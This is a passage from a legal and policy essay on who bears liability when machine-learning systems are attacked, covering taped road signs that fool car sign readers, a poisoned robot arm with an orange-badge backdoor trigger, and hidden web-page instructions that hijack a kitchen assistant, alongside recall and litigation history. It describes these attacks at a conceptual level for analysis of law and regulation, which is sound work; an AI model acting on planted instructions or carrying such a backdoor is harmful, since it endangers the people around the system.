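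The sign reader falls somewhere between the safe and the hammer. It is designed to read signs, not to resist sabotage. But signs stand unguarded beside the road, and since 2022 NHTSA has advised carmakers to consider that someone might alter them. A carmaker could still argue that it knew tampering was possible but had no reason to think it likely.

Poisoned training data creates a simpler problem for the defense, because there may be no later crime for the manufacturer to blame. In the robot arm example, the attacker acts before the arm leaves the factory, and the only later event is a worker putting on an orange badge, which may not be a crime if the worker doesn't know what the badge does. The manufacturer could argue that it was also a victim of the poisoning, but that would matter more in a negligence case than under strict liability.

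### What the courts have decided about the stolen cars

The rulings on duty concern whether lawsuits may go forward. None of them finds that the cars were defective or that Hyundai and Kia must pay.

Trial judges initially dismissed *Fox*, *Strench* and *Moshi* in Ohio and *Lawton* in Missouri, but in 2025 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, revived *Moshi*. The case record contains unusually strong evidence of foreseeability. Hyundai and Kia had praised immobilizers in earlier filings with regulators, so they understood that cars without them would be easy to steal. Thefts of the two brands also nearly doubled the overall rate of car theft in Columbus within two years. A carmaker whose engineers had never heard of attacks on sign readers would be in a better position than Hyundai and Kia.

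Seventeen cities and towns in seven states brought the largest group of claims, which were combined before Judge James Selna in California. In November 2023 he allowed nearly all of the claims to proceed. He reasoned that a carmaker can foresee that weak protection against theft will burden the people who have to respond to thefts. He also thought the burden of installing reasonable protection was slight compared with the harm. He considered the companies' fear of unlimited liability misplaced because the complaint concerned one specific decision about anti-theft technology.

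The companies appealed before trial, and on June 20, 2025, the Ninth Circuit treated the states differently, letting the negligence claims under Ohio and Wisconsin law continue. Bloomberg Law's *Kia, Hyundai Must Continue Defending Cities’ Negligence Claims* (2025) reports that the majority held that the cities had sufficiently alleged a duty of ordinary care. The law firm Dechert describes the court's analysis as focused on foreseeability. The Manhattan Institute accepts that Ohio and Wisconsin recognize duties based on foreseeability, but argues that New York does not. Whether a claim over the same missing part goes to trial or is dismissed can therefore depend on the state.

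The Ninth Circuit found no New York decision that settled whether Hyundai and Kia owed the cities a duty of reasonable care, so it asked the state's highest court. It did not treat *Hamilton*, the handgun case, as decisive because it saw important differences. The cities complained that the cars' design was flawed, whereas the *Hamilton* plaintiffs complained about the marketing and distribution of guns that were not defective and if anything "work too well." The court in *Hamilton* also had trial evidence, which failed to connect the manufacturers' marketing to the shootings. At this stage of the Hyundai and Kia case, the judges had to assume that the cities' factual claims were true, including that immobilizers would have prevented or reduced the harm.

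The Ninth Circuit was also unsure that the special-relationship rule applied. It noted that the rule rests on the same policy concerns as any other duty, such as avoiding limitless liability and placing responsibility on whoever can best prevent the harm. New York's judges might decide that careful design is a different obligation from controlling criminals, so the Chamber's main argument is open to challenge even in the state whose law favors it most.

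Judge Bridget Bade dissented. She would have rejected the negligence claims because, in her view, the federal theft-protection standard preempts them, meaning it displaces state law on the subject. Judge Selna had rejected that argument. A maker of sign readers would find the argument harder to use because no comparable federal standard covers altered signs.

The New York Court of Appeals, in *City of Buffalo v Hyundai Motor Am., Inc* (2025), agreed in September 2025 to decide whether a carmaker owes strangers a duty to design against foreseeable crime. A case page from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the case as settled on April 3, 2026, and New York still appears to have no ruling on the question.

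A more recent decision gives some idea of how the court might reason. On November 23, 2026, it ruled 4 to 3 that Meta, Alphabet and Reddit were not liable for a racist mass shooting at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*). Survivors and relatives of the victims had argued that the companies helped radicalize the gunman by designing their platforms to promote extreme content and encourage compulsive use. The majority held that the plaintiffs had not shown his actions to be "a natural and foreseeable consequence" of those design decisions.

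The decision helps companies because it ended product-design claims on the basis of a criminal's actions. But the majority opinion, as worded, treats foreseeability as important and does not suggest that the lack of a special relationship always decides the case. The causal chain was also much longer than in the sign case. The gunman read material online, came to believe it and decided to kill people, whereas a taped sign affects the car within seconds and without changing anyone's mind. Even so, three of the seven judges would have let the Buffalo case continue.

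In September 2026, the Ninth Circuit revived other claims over the stolen cars, which insurers had brought against the South Korean parent companies of Hyundai and Kia, as Santiago (2026) reports in *Appeals court reinstates insurer theft claims against Kia, Hyundai parents*. The ruling was about whether a court in California had jurisdiction over the parent companies and did not address responsibility for the thefts.

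### How far the comparison reaches

The stolen cars had no learned model, and thieves had to break parts of them by hand. Several other differences also matter:

| | Stolen Hyundai or Kia | Car at a taped sign |
|---|---|---|
| What the criminal does to the car | Breaks a window and the ignition | Nothing |
| Who is driving | The thief | The owner |
| How the car behaves | Normally, under a reckless driver | It speeds up because of a wrong reading |
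| Evidence that people commit the crime | Many thefts, with crashes and deaths | Mostly demonstrations by researchers |
| Available protection | Immobilizers, already common | Cross-checks, but no complete fix for the model |

NHTSA's reasoning for its refusal does not apply well to the altered sign. Hatipoglu referred to criminals who break open a steering column, but altering a sign breaks nothing on the car, and the owner is using the car as intended, by driving it on a public road. If NHTSA wanted to order a recall over the sign reader, it could distinguish the thefts on this ground without contradicting its letter, at least on the narrower reading.

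The car's own behavior is an even more important difference. A stolen Kia steers and brakes as it should, and a pedestrian gets hurt because the thief chooses to drive recklessly. When the sign reader misreads a speed limit as 80, the car itself speeds up while its owner is trying to drive normally. The cyclist can therefore say that the product malfunctioned, which the pedestrian cannot easily say about the Kia. The building in *Waters* also differs from the sign reader, because its broken lock gave a criminal a place to commit an assault but the building itself didn't injure anyone.

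The cyclist would also differ from the cities as a plaintiff. The cities wanted money for police work and damaged public property, and acknowledged that they could not bring product liability claims because they were not users or consumers of the cars. The briefs on duty therefore deal with negligence and contain little about strict liability. New York has allowed injured bystanders to bring product liability claims since the 1970s, so the cyclist could probably bring one. The carmaker would then have to argue mainly that its car was not defective or that the tape was a superseding cause.

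A large number of potential plaintiffs should not prevent such a claim. A carmaker whose brakes fail may already have to compensate any cyclist its cars hit, and nobody thinks this makes it an insurer against all accidents. But physical injury alone is not enough. The woman in *Waters* was a victim of violence and the plaintiffs in *Hamilton* had lost relatives, but none of them won. The cyclist has a stronger claim because the product itself failed.

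The maker of a car that misreads a taped sign has a better argument about foreseeability than Hyundai and Kia do about thefts. Car theft has an obvious reward and a long history, while someone who tapes a sign gains nothing except perhaps the satisfaction of causing a crash. Hyundai and Kia could see thefts rising each month, but the maker of the sign reader may know only of experiments. Motive could also matter, because a court may be more willing to treat deliberate violence as a superseding cause. Joyriders usually want the car and cause injuries through recklessness, but a person who tapes a sign near a school may want to hurt someone.

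The carmaker can also point out that an immobilizer is a familiar part that its competitors already used. That made it easy for Judge Selna to compare a slight burden with serious harm. The comparison would be harder if the cyclist demanded a model that no altered sign could fool, and easier if the cyclist asked only that the car check a sudden jump from 30 to 80 before acting on it.

The arguments in the briefs apply more directly to an intruder who uses a stolen password to take over a car's computer, because the intruder gets past a lock and then controls the car, much as a thief does. If someone stops the shuttle bus with false laser echoes, an injured passenger may have a claim against the company that runs the bus, even under New York's strict rule, because a bus company has a special relationship with its passengers. The manufacturer could still argue that it owed the passenger no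 duty to guard against a stranger with a laser.

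## The view that flaws in learned models belong to cybersecurity law

A carmaker might accept that its sign reader's misreading is a problem but call it a security weakness rather than a safety defect. On this view, the carmaker should look for, report and reduce such weaknesses as software companies do. Musser and colleagues make a detailed case for this approach in a report that came out of a July 2022 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and a Stanford policy program. Participants included industry security specialists, academic researchers, lawyers and officials.

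Most of them wanted to extend existing cybersecurity processes and law to AI flaws and saw no need to amend anti-hacking laws. They also thought it too early for a comprehensive law on liability, because nobody yet understood how existing law would apply. There had been few real attacks to learn from. In a collection of cases kept by MITRE, a US research organization, they found only one attack by outsiders that matched a type researchers study, the poisoning of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which internet users taught to make racist remarks. The lack of experience was a good reason to wait in 2023, but it doesn't show that cybersecurity law is the right place for flaws that injure people.

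### Four differences from ordinary software flaws

Suppose a car's phone app unlocks the doors for any password because a programmer forgot a check. The company can remove the flaw by adding the check and sending out an update. Musser and colleagues describe four ways in which flaws in learned models differ from this one.

Because these flaws arise from data and training, engineers can seldom predict them and can't test every possible input. Two carmakers could train the same code on different pictures and end up with sign readers that fail on different strips of tape.

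The flaws may also be impossible to patch. Retraining a model can be expensive, can make it worse at ordinary inputs and may introduce new flaws. A retrained sign reader might read taped signs correctly but misread more signs in the rain. Companies are therefore more likely to keep using a model with a known flaw and reduce the risk in another way, such as by limiting how quickly the car can accelerate.

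If a company keeps retraining its model on new data, some flaws may disappear and others appear. A strip of tape that causes an error in March may have no effect in April, while a different strip starts to cause one. Companies may also adapt a model separately for many devices, so an attack or fix that works on one device may not work on another.

Finally, it is often unclear what counts as a vulnerability. Sunglasses can make a face harder to recognize, for example, and a camera may receive the same picture from a burglar avoiding recognition as from a visitor on a sunny day. A definition based on intent would make the failure a vulnerability only when the burglar causes it, while a definition based on the picture would also count the visitor's sunglasses as an attack.

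The registry that assigns identification numbers to software flaws usually avoids this problem by letting the company responsible for a product decide what counts as a vulnerability. For the sign reader, the carmaker would decide. The problem is smaller in safety law because whether something is a hazard doesn't depend on intent.

Musser and colleagues conclude that the differences are too small to justify separate processes. But the usual process depends heavily on patches, since researchers report a flaw privately and the details are published only after the company fixes it. The workshop participants disagreed about what to do when no fix exists. One thought more secrecy might be better, because publishing an unpatched flaw encourages attacks. Another replied that secrecy mainly makes sense while a company is writing a patch, and that otherwise users should be told so they can protect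 themselves. Both arguments apply to the tape, since anyone can copy it from a photograph, but drivers who have never heard of it won't think to switch the feature off.

### A drone and no standard to judge it by

Siva Kumar and colleagues discussed liability in an early paper, published in 2018, for machine-learning researchers without legal training. In their scenario, adversarial examples cause a consumer drone's image recognition to fail, and the drone causes damage or injures someone. They ask whether the manufacturer was negligent, and cite an argument that adversarial examples will exist as long as a model makes any errors on its test data. Even the best available model makes some errors, so the manufacturer could not have bought one without the flaw.

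Without an industry standard, a court could not easily compare the manufacturer with other careful companies. The researchers also expected that the failure would be hard to trace. A drone maker might take a model that academics had published, convert it to a different software framework and run it on a commercial cloud service. If the drone then hits someone, it may be hard to tell which component caused the accident. This matters less under strict liability, where the manufacturer is responsible for the whole drone.

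The researchers asked their colleagues for public benchmarks that compare attacks and defenses, which would help courts and engineers decide what reasonable care requires. They also wanted systems designed for forensics, with useful logs and alerts during an attack. Without logs, a person injured in a drone crash may be unable to show whether an altered image, the wind or the pilot caused it.

Much more guidance has become available since then. NIST released the first version of its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. *No CVE, No Problem*, a blog post by the security company Zafran, lists other efforts, including a ranking of risks to language-model applications by the security group OWASP, MITRE's ATLAS catalog of attack techniques, and a public database of AI vulnerabilities. These and NIST's taxonomy of attacks make it hard for a drone maker to claim that nobody warned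 it.

But this guidance mostly names attacks and recommends procedures. It does not specify how often a drone's image recognition must withstand an attack. A court could use the guidance against a company that never tested for altered images, but it would be less useful against one that tested, found some failures and sold the drone anyway.

### Whether tricking a robot is hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) is the main US anti-hacking law. Congress passed it in 1986 with conventional intruders in mind. One provision prohibits obtaining information by accessing a computer without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. Another prohibits knowingly transmitting "a program, information, code, or command" and thereby intentionally causing damage to a computer without authorization.

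Calo and colleagues apply the act to a hypothetical crime. An engineer at a driverless-car company discovers how to alter a stop sign so that a car accelerates instead of stopping. The company's founder takes his own cars off the road and then alters signs near a competitor's plant. One of the competitor's cars misses a stop sign and hits another vehicle, injuring someone.

A prosecutor could argue that the founder transmitted information from the sign to the car and so endangered the public. The defense could answer that he got around no security measure, and that changing something a camera might see is very different from sending computer code. Calo and colleagues find both arguments plausible, and earlier cases support each side. In *United States v. Mitra*, a man jammed the radio system that dispatched police, and the court treated his radio signal as a transmission under the act. In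 *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found that pressing buttons in a certain order made a poker machine declare him the winner, and the court refused to apply the act because he had not got around any security. False laser echoes that stop a shuttle bus seem closer to the jammed radio, since the attacker sends a signal to the machine, but a court could compare the tape to either case.

Calo and colleagues also worry about where a broad reading would lead. In another example, a shoplifter wears makeup that causes face recognition to mistake her for someone else. If the founder transmits information by altering a sign, the shoplifter arguably does so by altering her face, and so does anyone who wears such makeup for privacy. They don't think physical harm can distinguish the cases, because tricking a car doesn't always hurt anyone and the statute doesn't always require harm.

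Later writers have disagreed about how the act applies. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) thought sending a model adversarial examples would probably violate neither provision. The model gives a wrong answer but remains complete and usable, so there is no "damage" in the legal sense. They thought poisoning a model's training data probably does count as damage. But the attacker they considered was a legitimate user of an online image recognition service. A court might find it harder to say that a car was undamaged after a false reading caused it to crash.

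In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court narrowed the access provision and asked whether the "gates" to a part of a computer are up or down for the person concerned. Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argues that a user who words a prompt to get around a model's restrictions has passed a closed gate. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, concludes that nobody passes a closed gate when instructions are hidden on a web page, because the attacker writes only on the attacker's own page and the AI system reads it with permission. Khanna's account fits the recipe page that turns on the oven better, because the page's author never uses the kitchen assistant.

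The Ninth Circuit ruled on a related question in August 2026, in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that the court held, on the facts presented, that the user of Perplexity's AI browser, not the browser itself, accesses Amazon's website. Another law firm, ZwillGen, stresses that the ruling came at an early stage and left most of Amazon's claim undecided. The ruling concerned a tool that did what its user wanted, so it offers little guidance on cases where a stranger hijacks the tool.

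Access may not matter much in the oven case, because the damage provision does not require it. A prosecutor would still have to show that text on a web page counts as a transmission to the assistant's computer, and that whoever wrote the text intended the damage.

### Who is pursued after an injury

According to Calo and colleagues, the CFAA imposes no liability for designing or making a vulnerable product. Victims can sue under it only the person who violated it. If taping a sign counts as hacking, the injured cyclist may therefore gain a federal claim against whoever taped it, but no new claim against the carmaker.

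A person who tapes a stop sign can still go to prison even if the taping does not count as hacking. Musser and colleagues think that an attack on a stop sign that hurt bystanders might be difficult to prosecute under the CFAA but fairly easy to prosecute as endangerment. Whether the taping counts as hacking may matter more to the carmaker. If judges decide that it does, the carmaker can more easily argue that a computer crime was a superseding cause of the crash. If they decide that it doesn't, the crash looks more like an ordinary failure to read a damaged sign.

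Calo and colleagues worry that if tricking a model isn't hacking, companies would have too little reason to make their products harder to trick. The Federal Trade Commission's security cases have concerned conventional intrusions, but the researchers suggest that the agency could also act against companies whose physical products are too easy to trick, without deciding that tricking is hacking. This separation is sensible because an attacker's guilt under the CFAA doesn't determine whether a car was safe enough to sell.

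The CFAA can also limit the evidence available, because it has no exception for security research and people who test products without permission risk being prosecuted or sued. Since May 2022, a Justice Department policy has told federal prosecutors to decline cases against good-faith researchers, but companies can still sue them. Without independent tests, a cyclist may struggle to prove that a car misreads road signs that have tape on them.

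### Flaw reporting and registries since 2023

The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) program gives each publicly disclosed software flaw an identification number, so that companies and researchers can refer to the same flaw. As of September 2022, Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a flaw in a machine-learning model. In that case, researchers had copied the model behind Proofpoint's email filter and used the copy to write messages that got past the filter.

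The CVE program formed a working group on AI in August 2024. By October 2025, the group had drafted a playbook on when flaws in AI products should get a CVE number, according to the minutes of the CVE Board (2025). The group's members emphasized that most problems arise in the applications that use models rather than in the models themselves.

In *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, NVIDIA, which makes chips and software for AI, argues that a model that mistakes an altered stop sign for a speed limit sign does not have a vulnerability in the CVE sense. It says that the model works as trained, that attackers can fool other models too, and that a CVE number would not tell users what to fix. NVIDIA allows a possible exception for models with a deliberately planted backdoor, such as one that makes a robot arm ignore workers with orange badges, because users can identify and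 replace the particular model file. Palo Alto Networks' *Bridging Cybersecurity and AI* agrees that attacks like the altered stop sign don't fit the CVE system, but concludes that companies need a new way to share information about them.

NVIDIA's argument is less helpful to carmakers than it may seem, because the company places the fault in the application that fails to detect or limit bad inputs, which in the sign case is the car.

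It is uncertain how well the registry handles AI flaws. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, analyzed AI-related entries from 2021 to 2025 because it was unclear whether the program was ready for them. The program has since faced a surge in ordinary software flaws, many found with AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reported a forecast of 70,135 new entries for 2026, about 46 percent more than in 2025. Participants at the CVE Program's July forum (2026) complained of duplicate reports, false alarms and too few people to fix what the tools find. Because the surge is in ordinary software flaws, it doesn't mean that flaws in learned models are getting more attention.

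*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws. Their forms had 7 to 53 fields, and only three systems accepted anonymous reports. The study found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could have the same flaw, and concluded that AI flaw reporting is "decades behind" reporting for other software. It defines hazards and vulnerabilities in the same words, as conditions that may lead to an incident, and distinguishes them mainly by who uses the term: safety engineers say "hazard" and security professionals say "vulnerability".

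Their own system, FLARE-AI, lets someone send one form to several developers, databases and security organizations. It is voluntary and does not prepare reports for regulators, though some recipients can forward them. A report about the tape could therefore reach the security community but not NHTSA, which can order a recall.

### Why disclosure is not enough after an injury

Suppose reporting works perfectly, so that a researcher discovers the tape, the carmaker confirms the problem, and every car receives a better model within a month. Future cyclists are safer, but the cyclist who was hit before the update still has hospital bills, and neither a registry entry nor a software update pays them. Musser and colleagues don't claim that reporting compensates people who have already been hurt.

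Cybersecurity agencies also usually lack the power to order a recall. The main US agency, CISA, can publish warnings and require federal civilian agencies to fix their own systems, but it has no general power to make a carmaker recall its cars. In the EU, however, the Cyber Resilience Act lets national authorities order recalls of insecure products, though not of cars.

American cybersecurity law is also a weak basis for regulating flaws in learned models. Musser and colleagues describe it as a patchwork that covers areas such as health data, financial information and critical infrastructure but gives most companies no clear statutory duties. Applying it to the sign reader might add little to what the carmaker already has to do. Musser and colleagues also make recommendations for "high-risk" AI, but these don't fill the gap because they use the term for systems that influence socially sensitive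 decisions, such as who gets a loan or a job.

Supporters of the cybersecurity approach could reply that it isn't meant to compensate victims. A warning that prevents a crash helps a cyclist more than winning a lawsuit afterward, and an update can reach cars faster than a disputed recall. These are good reasons to require disclosure, but they don't conflict with liability. Khanna, for example, wants both a broader anti-hacking law and a duty for companies to take reasonable steps to protect the AI agents they deploy from hidden instructions.

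The two approaches can still conflict. A carmaker that looks for flaws and records them creates evidence that it knew about the danger, which an injured person could use in a negligence case. Musser and colleagues note that some organizations may prefer not to learn about vulnerabilities in their AI systems. But not knowing about a flaw gives a carmaker limited protection in a negligence case and even less under strict liability.

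## Whether a flaw counts before anyone has exploited it

A company that learns of a dangerous flaw before any criminal has used it must decide whether the flaw is already a safety defect. Fiat Chrysler faced this decision in 2015, after researchers took control of a Jeep remotely. It denied that the flaw was a defect but recalled about 1.4 million vehicles. Owners who sued over the flaw lost because they could not show that it had injured them.

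### How the Jeep recall came about

The flaw was in touchscreen radios that connected to a mobile phone network. FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American company, told NHTSA in a chronology that outside testers had found the flaw in January 2014. Somebody had left a communications port open by mistake, so the radio accepted commands without checking who sent them. The radio's supplier started on a fix immediately. New cars began to receive it in July 2014, but owners of 2013 and 2014 models had to wait until July 2015.

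By then, two security researchers had used the radio to take control of a Jeep Cherokee while a *Wired* journalist was driving it. They could affect the brakes, steering, throttle and ignition, according to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2016), a summary of the agency's later investigation. The researchers gave NHTSA a written report on July 20, and *Wired* published its article the next day.

A Fiat Chrysler committee had approved free software updates under an extended warranty, and on July 15 the company told NHTSA that it would notify dealers and write to customers. On July 21, NHTSA asked for a safety recall instead. A recall is more demanding because the company must report its progress to the agency and may not sell new cars with the defect until it has fixed them.

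On July 23, the mobile network operator blocked the open port nationwide, which stopped long-distance attacks without owners having to do anything. The committee met the same day and decided that the flaw was not a defect under the Safety Act, but that the company would recall the cars out of caution and in cooperation with NHTSA. The company knew of no complaints, crashes or injuries, and of no real attack on any of its cars.

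### Whether Fiat Chrysler admitted a defect

FCA US described the flaw differently to the public, to NHTSA and to owners. Its public *Statement* (2015) said that "no defect has been found" and that unauthorized manipulation of a car is a crime. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2015), the form that manufacturers file with NHTSA, the company wrote that it "has not made a determination" that the flaw was a defect, which is weaker than the committee's decision that it was not one. But in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, the company wrote that it had decided that "a defect, which relates to motor vehicle safety, exists."

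The sentence in the letter that reads like an admission is weak evidence of what the company believed, because federal regulations prescribe it for recall letters. FCA US's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2017), an amended version of the form, keeps the company's original wording. It raises the estimated share of vehicles with the defect from 0 to 1 percent, although every recalled car had one of the affected radios.

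NHTSA immediately rejected the company's statement in a July 24 letter, *Radio Software Security Vulnerabilities* (2015), writing that the statement had "no force or effect" on the company's duty to complete the recall.

Fiat Chrysler may have had good reasons to avoid the word "defect." If the open port was a defect in July 2015, it was presumably already one in January 2014, when the testers found it. Admitting a defect would have raised questions about why the company had not notified owners during those eighteen months, and could have helped anyone who later sued.

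### What the recall established

The recall shows that NHTSA was willing to act on a demonstration alone. When NHTSA opened its investigation on July 24, the agency's *ODI Resume* (2015) listed no complaints, crashes or injuries, only the researchers' demonstration, but it still referred to a "software security defect condition."

By January 2016, investigators had reviewed 30 complaints and reports from owners who thought hackers might have stolen from their cars or interfered with them, 26 of them made after the magazine article appeared. Most concerned features such as the radio or air conditioning, but three involved stalled engines and one involved sudden acceleration. The investigators confirmed hacking in none of them. NHTSA closed the investigation because the fixes seemed to work, but said that closing it was not a finding that no safety defect existed. In the meantime, Fiat Chrysler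 had recalled another 7,810 cars with the same kind of radio.

The recall is nevertheless a weak precedent. Because Fiat Chrysler agreed to it, NHTSA never had to prove a defect and no judge reviewed its reasoning. A carmaker that refused to recall a sign reader could raise in court every objection that Fiat Chrysler chose not to. NHTSA could answer that it has previously requested a recall when no one had been injured, but that request would not bind the court.

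The Jeep was also an easier case than the sign reader. The company itself acknowledged that the open port was a mistake, and engineers could close it completely. The sign reader misreads the taped sign while running exactly as its maker released it, and retraining might only replace one weakness with another. An intruder could also attack a Jeep from far away, while tape affects only the cars that pass the sign.

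The sign reader is more worrying in one respect, because it is easier to attack. According to Fiat Chrysler, the researchers needed extensive technical knowledge, physical access to a car and a long time to write their code, whereas anyone can copy a strip of tape from a photograph. An agency willing to act against the harder attack would have trouble explaining why the easier one was too unlikely to matter, at least once somebody had published the tape pattern.

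Owners could install the update from a USB drive that FCA US mailed them, or have a dealer install it. By October 2015, the company had fixed about 38 percent of the vehicles. FCA US's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) counted 1,397,612 of 1,416,832 vehicles, or 98.6 percent, as remedied by July 2017. That count includes vehicles that the company inspected and found not to need the fix.

### Why the owners lost their lawsuit

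Four owners sued FCA US and Harman, which made the radios, soon after the magazine article. Nobody had hacked their cars. They argued that they would have paid less if they had known about the flaw. They also alleged that the update had not fixed the underlying problem, because an intruder who got into the radio could still reach critical systems such as the brakes and steering.

The first judge, Michael Reagan, let the case proceed and in 2018 allowed the four to represent other owners in Illinois, Michigan and Missouri. After he retired, Judge Staci Yandle took over and dismissed the case in March 2020. Yandle (2020), in *Flynn et al v. FCA US LLC et al*, held that the owners lacked standing because they had shown no actual or imminent injury.

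The owners relied on two cases in which people had sued over dangerous products that had not hurt them. In *Aqua Dots*, parents had bought toy beads that could poison a child who swallowed them. In *Cole*, drivers had side airbags that could inflate without a crash. Yandle distinguished both cases because the defects were undisputed and some units had already caused harm. Only one of the Fiat Chrysler cars had ever been hacked, by trained researchers in a controlled setting.

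Yandle found *Cahen v. Toyota* more persuasive, in which federal courts in California had held that the risk of a car being hacked in the future was too speculative to count as an injury. The Jeep owners' experts had estimated the overpayment from a survey in which consumers chose between vehicle features. Yandle answered that the flaw had not demonstrably affected the market for the cars. The owners did not claim that their radios had malfunctioned, that they had stopped driving, or that they had sold a car at a loss.

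Yandle also wrote that vulnerabilities do not make the radio system defective "when no vehicles have ever manifested the alleged defect." The remark carries little weight, because she concluded in the same order that she had no authority to decide the merits, so the court never ruled on whether the flaw was a defect. A carmaker could still quote it against NHTSA, which had taken the opposite position on the same cars.

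In July 2022 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court above her, affirmed the dismissal on narrower grounds. According to Justia's summary of the decision, *Flynn v. FCA US LLC* (2022), the owners needed evidence of their loss by that stage of the case but still relied on allegations and legal arguments. On appeal they pointed to their experts' reports, but the judges rejected these as coming "far too late" (Inside Privacy, 2022). The decision seems to leave open claims by owners who produce good evidence of a lower price early enough.

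The same flaw can justify a recall without giving owners grounds to sue, because a regulator adds up the risk across all the cars, while each owner has to show an injury of their own. Suppose that each of the 1.4 million vehicles had a one in 200,000 chance of injuring someone through an attack. NHTSA could then expect seven injuries, more than GM's expert had predicted in *Carburetors*. But an individual owner would face a risk of 0.0005 percent, which a judge would be unlikely to call imminent. A recall can also weaken the owner's case, since a free update removes much of the danger.

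Owners of a car with the sign reader would probably face the same obstacle if they sued before a crash. They would have one stronger argument, because any of them could show on a test track that their own car misreads the taped sign. The trial court in *Cahen* required more than an alleged overpayment when a product "has not malfunctioned," and a car that accelerates to 80 at a 30 sign has arguably malfunctioned. The carmaker would reply that a staged test proves no more than the staged hacking of the Jeep did.

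The injured cyclist does not have this problem, because a broken leg is a concrete injury. *Flynn* would therefore not bar the cyclist's lawsuit. The carmaker might still cite Yandle's remark about defects, but the remark would fit badly because the car had already misread a sign on a public road.

### Medical devices before they reach patients

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, but makers of many medical devices need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling them. The FDA can therefore act on a security flaw before a device reaches patients.

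The FDA's clearest power comes from section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect in March 2023. The section covers "cyber devices," which contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. The FDA interprets this broadly, so a device with a USB port can qualify even if its maker never meant it to go online. Applicants must submit a list of software components and a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after sale. They must also maintain processes that give a reasonable assurance of cybersecurity.

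Manufacturers must supply updates on a regular schedule for known unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. Both duties apply even if no attack has taken place.

The FDA treats cybersecurity as part of device safety in its current guidance, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026). It tells manufacturers to consider the exploitation of known vulnerabilities or weak security controls as "reasonably foreseeable failure modes." A company that follows this advice cannot dismiss an attack as someone else's crime, as NHTSA arguably did with the thefts of Hyundai and Kia cars.

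The guidance gives the example of software that controls alarms at a hospital nursing station and lacks the encryption needed against a newly identified threat. An attack could make the alarms inaccurate, but the FDA does not need to wait for one. It may ask for more test data, and would probably refuse to clear the product if the data are inadequate. Although the guidance is not binding, a refusal keeps the product off the market.

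The FDA also explains why a low failure rate is less reassuring in security testing than in ordinary software testing, where a company may reasonably leave a rare fault unfixed. An attacker can trigger a rare fault deliberately, so the company may have to fix it. The same reasoning applies to a learned model that misreads one picture in a million, if an attacker can produce that picture at will.

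However, the guidance contains little on AI. The FDA writes that its general security objectives apply to devices containing AI. These include checking that data and commands are authentic, limiting who can give commands, and being able to install updates quickly. These objectives work best against intruders. For example, an insulin pump that checks where its glucose readings come from can reject false readings that a stranger sends by radio, but the check would not reveal that someone had poisoned the data used to train the pump's dosing model.

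The FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections alone among the changes unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Retraining a model may fit that description, yet it can introduce new weaknesses. A manufacturer could read the passage as permission to submit less security information about a retrained model. The FDA could still ask for more, because it also says it will consider known security concerns whatever the type of change.

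The FDA has proposed more specific advice in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025). It covers threats such as data poisoning and model theft, according to a summary by the law firm Hunton, *FDA Issues Draft Guidance on Managing Cybersecurity Risks Affecting AI-Enabled Devices*. But the FDA marked the guidance as a draft and "not for implementation," and the security company Blue Goat Cyber still described it as a draft in October 2026.

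FDA reviewers seem to be asking about these attacks anyway. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* reports a "dramatic increase" in security questions specific to AI devices, including some about data poisoning and some about products that do not connect to the internet. The law firm sells advice on the subject, but if it is right, manufacturers already have to address attacks on learned models before they can sell a device.

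### The pacemaker recall

The FDA has also used recalls to address flaws that nobody is known to have exploited. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, describes a 2017 recall of pacemakers as the agency's first over a cybersecurity risk. The recall covered 465,000 devices in the United States made by St. Jude Medical, which Abbott owned by then.

ICS-CERT, the US government's industrial security team, explained in *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017) that an attacker near the patient could get around the pacemaker's authentication and send it radio commands that drain the battery or pace the heart wrongly. Researchers had demonstrated such attacks publicly, but an attacker would have needed considerable skill. The FDA knew of no patient harmed, according to the announcement reproduced in BioSpace's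 *FDA Recalls 465,000 St. Jude Medical Pacemakers Over Hacking Fears* (2017).

A recall of a medical device can be a correction rather than a removal, so no patient had to give up a pacemaker. A doctor could install new software in about three minutes without surgery, and the FDA advised against removing the devices just as a precaution. Because the update carried its own risk, the FDA advised patients to discuss it with their doctors at their next regular visit and did not tell all of them to have it.

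In earlier updates, 0.003 percent of devices had stopped working completely and 0.023 percent had lost their settings. At those rates, updating all 465,000 patients' pacemakers would have caused about 14 to fail completely and about 107 to lose their settings. Nobody knew how many attacks the update would prevent, and it might have prevented none. For patients who depended on their pacemakers, the FDA suggested installing the update where doctors could provide temporary pacing.

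These figures are a better argument against treating every vulnerability as an emergency than against calling it a defect. The FDA could first require that a fix be available and then leave the decision about each patient to a doctor. Carmakers may face a similar choice if a retrained sign reader resists tape but misreads more signs in the rain. But they can stop the sign reader from raising the car's speed until they have a better fix, whereas a pacemaker patient cannot simply have the device switched off.

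### Household products that become hazardous after sale

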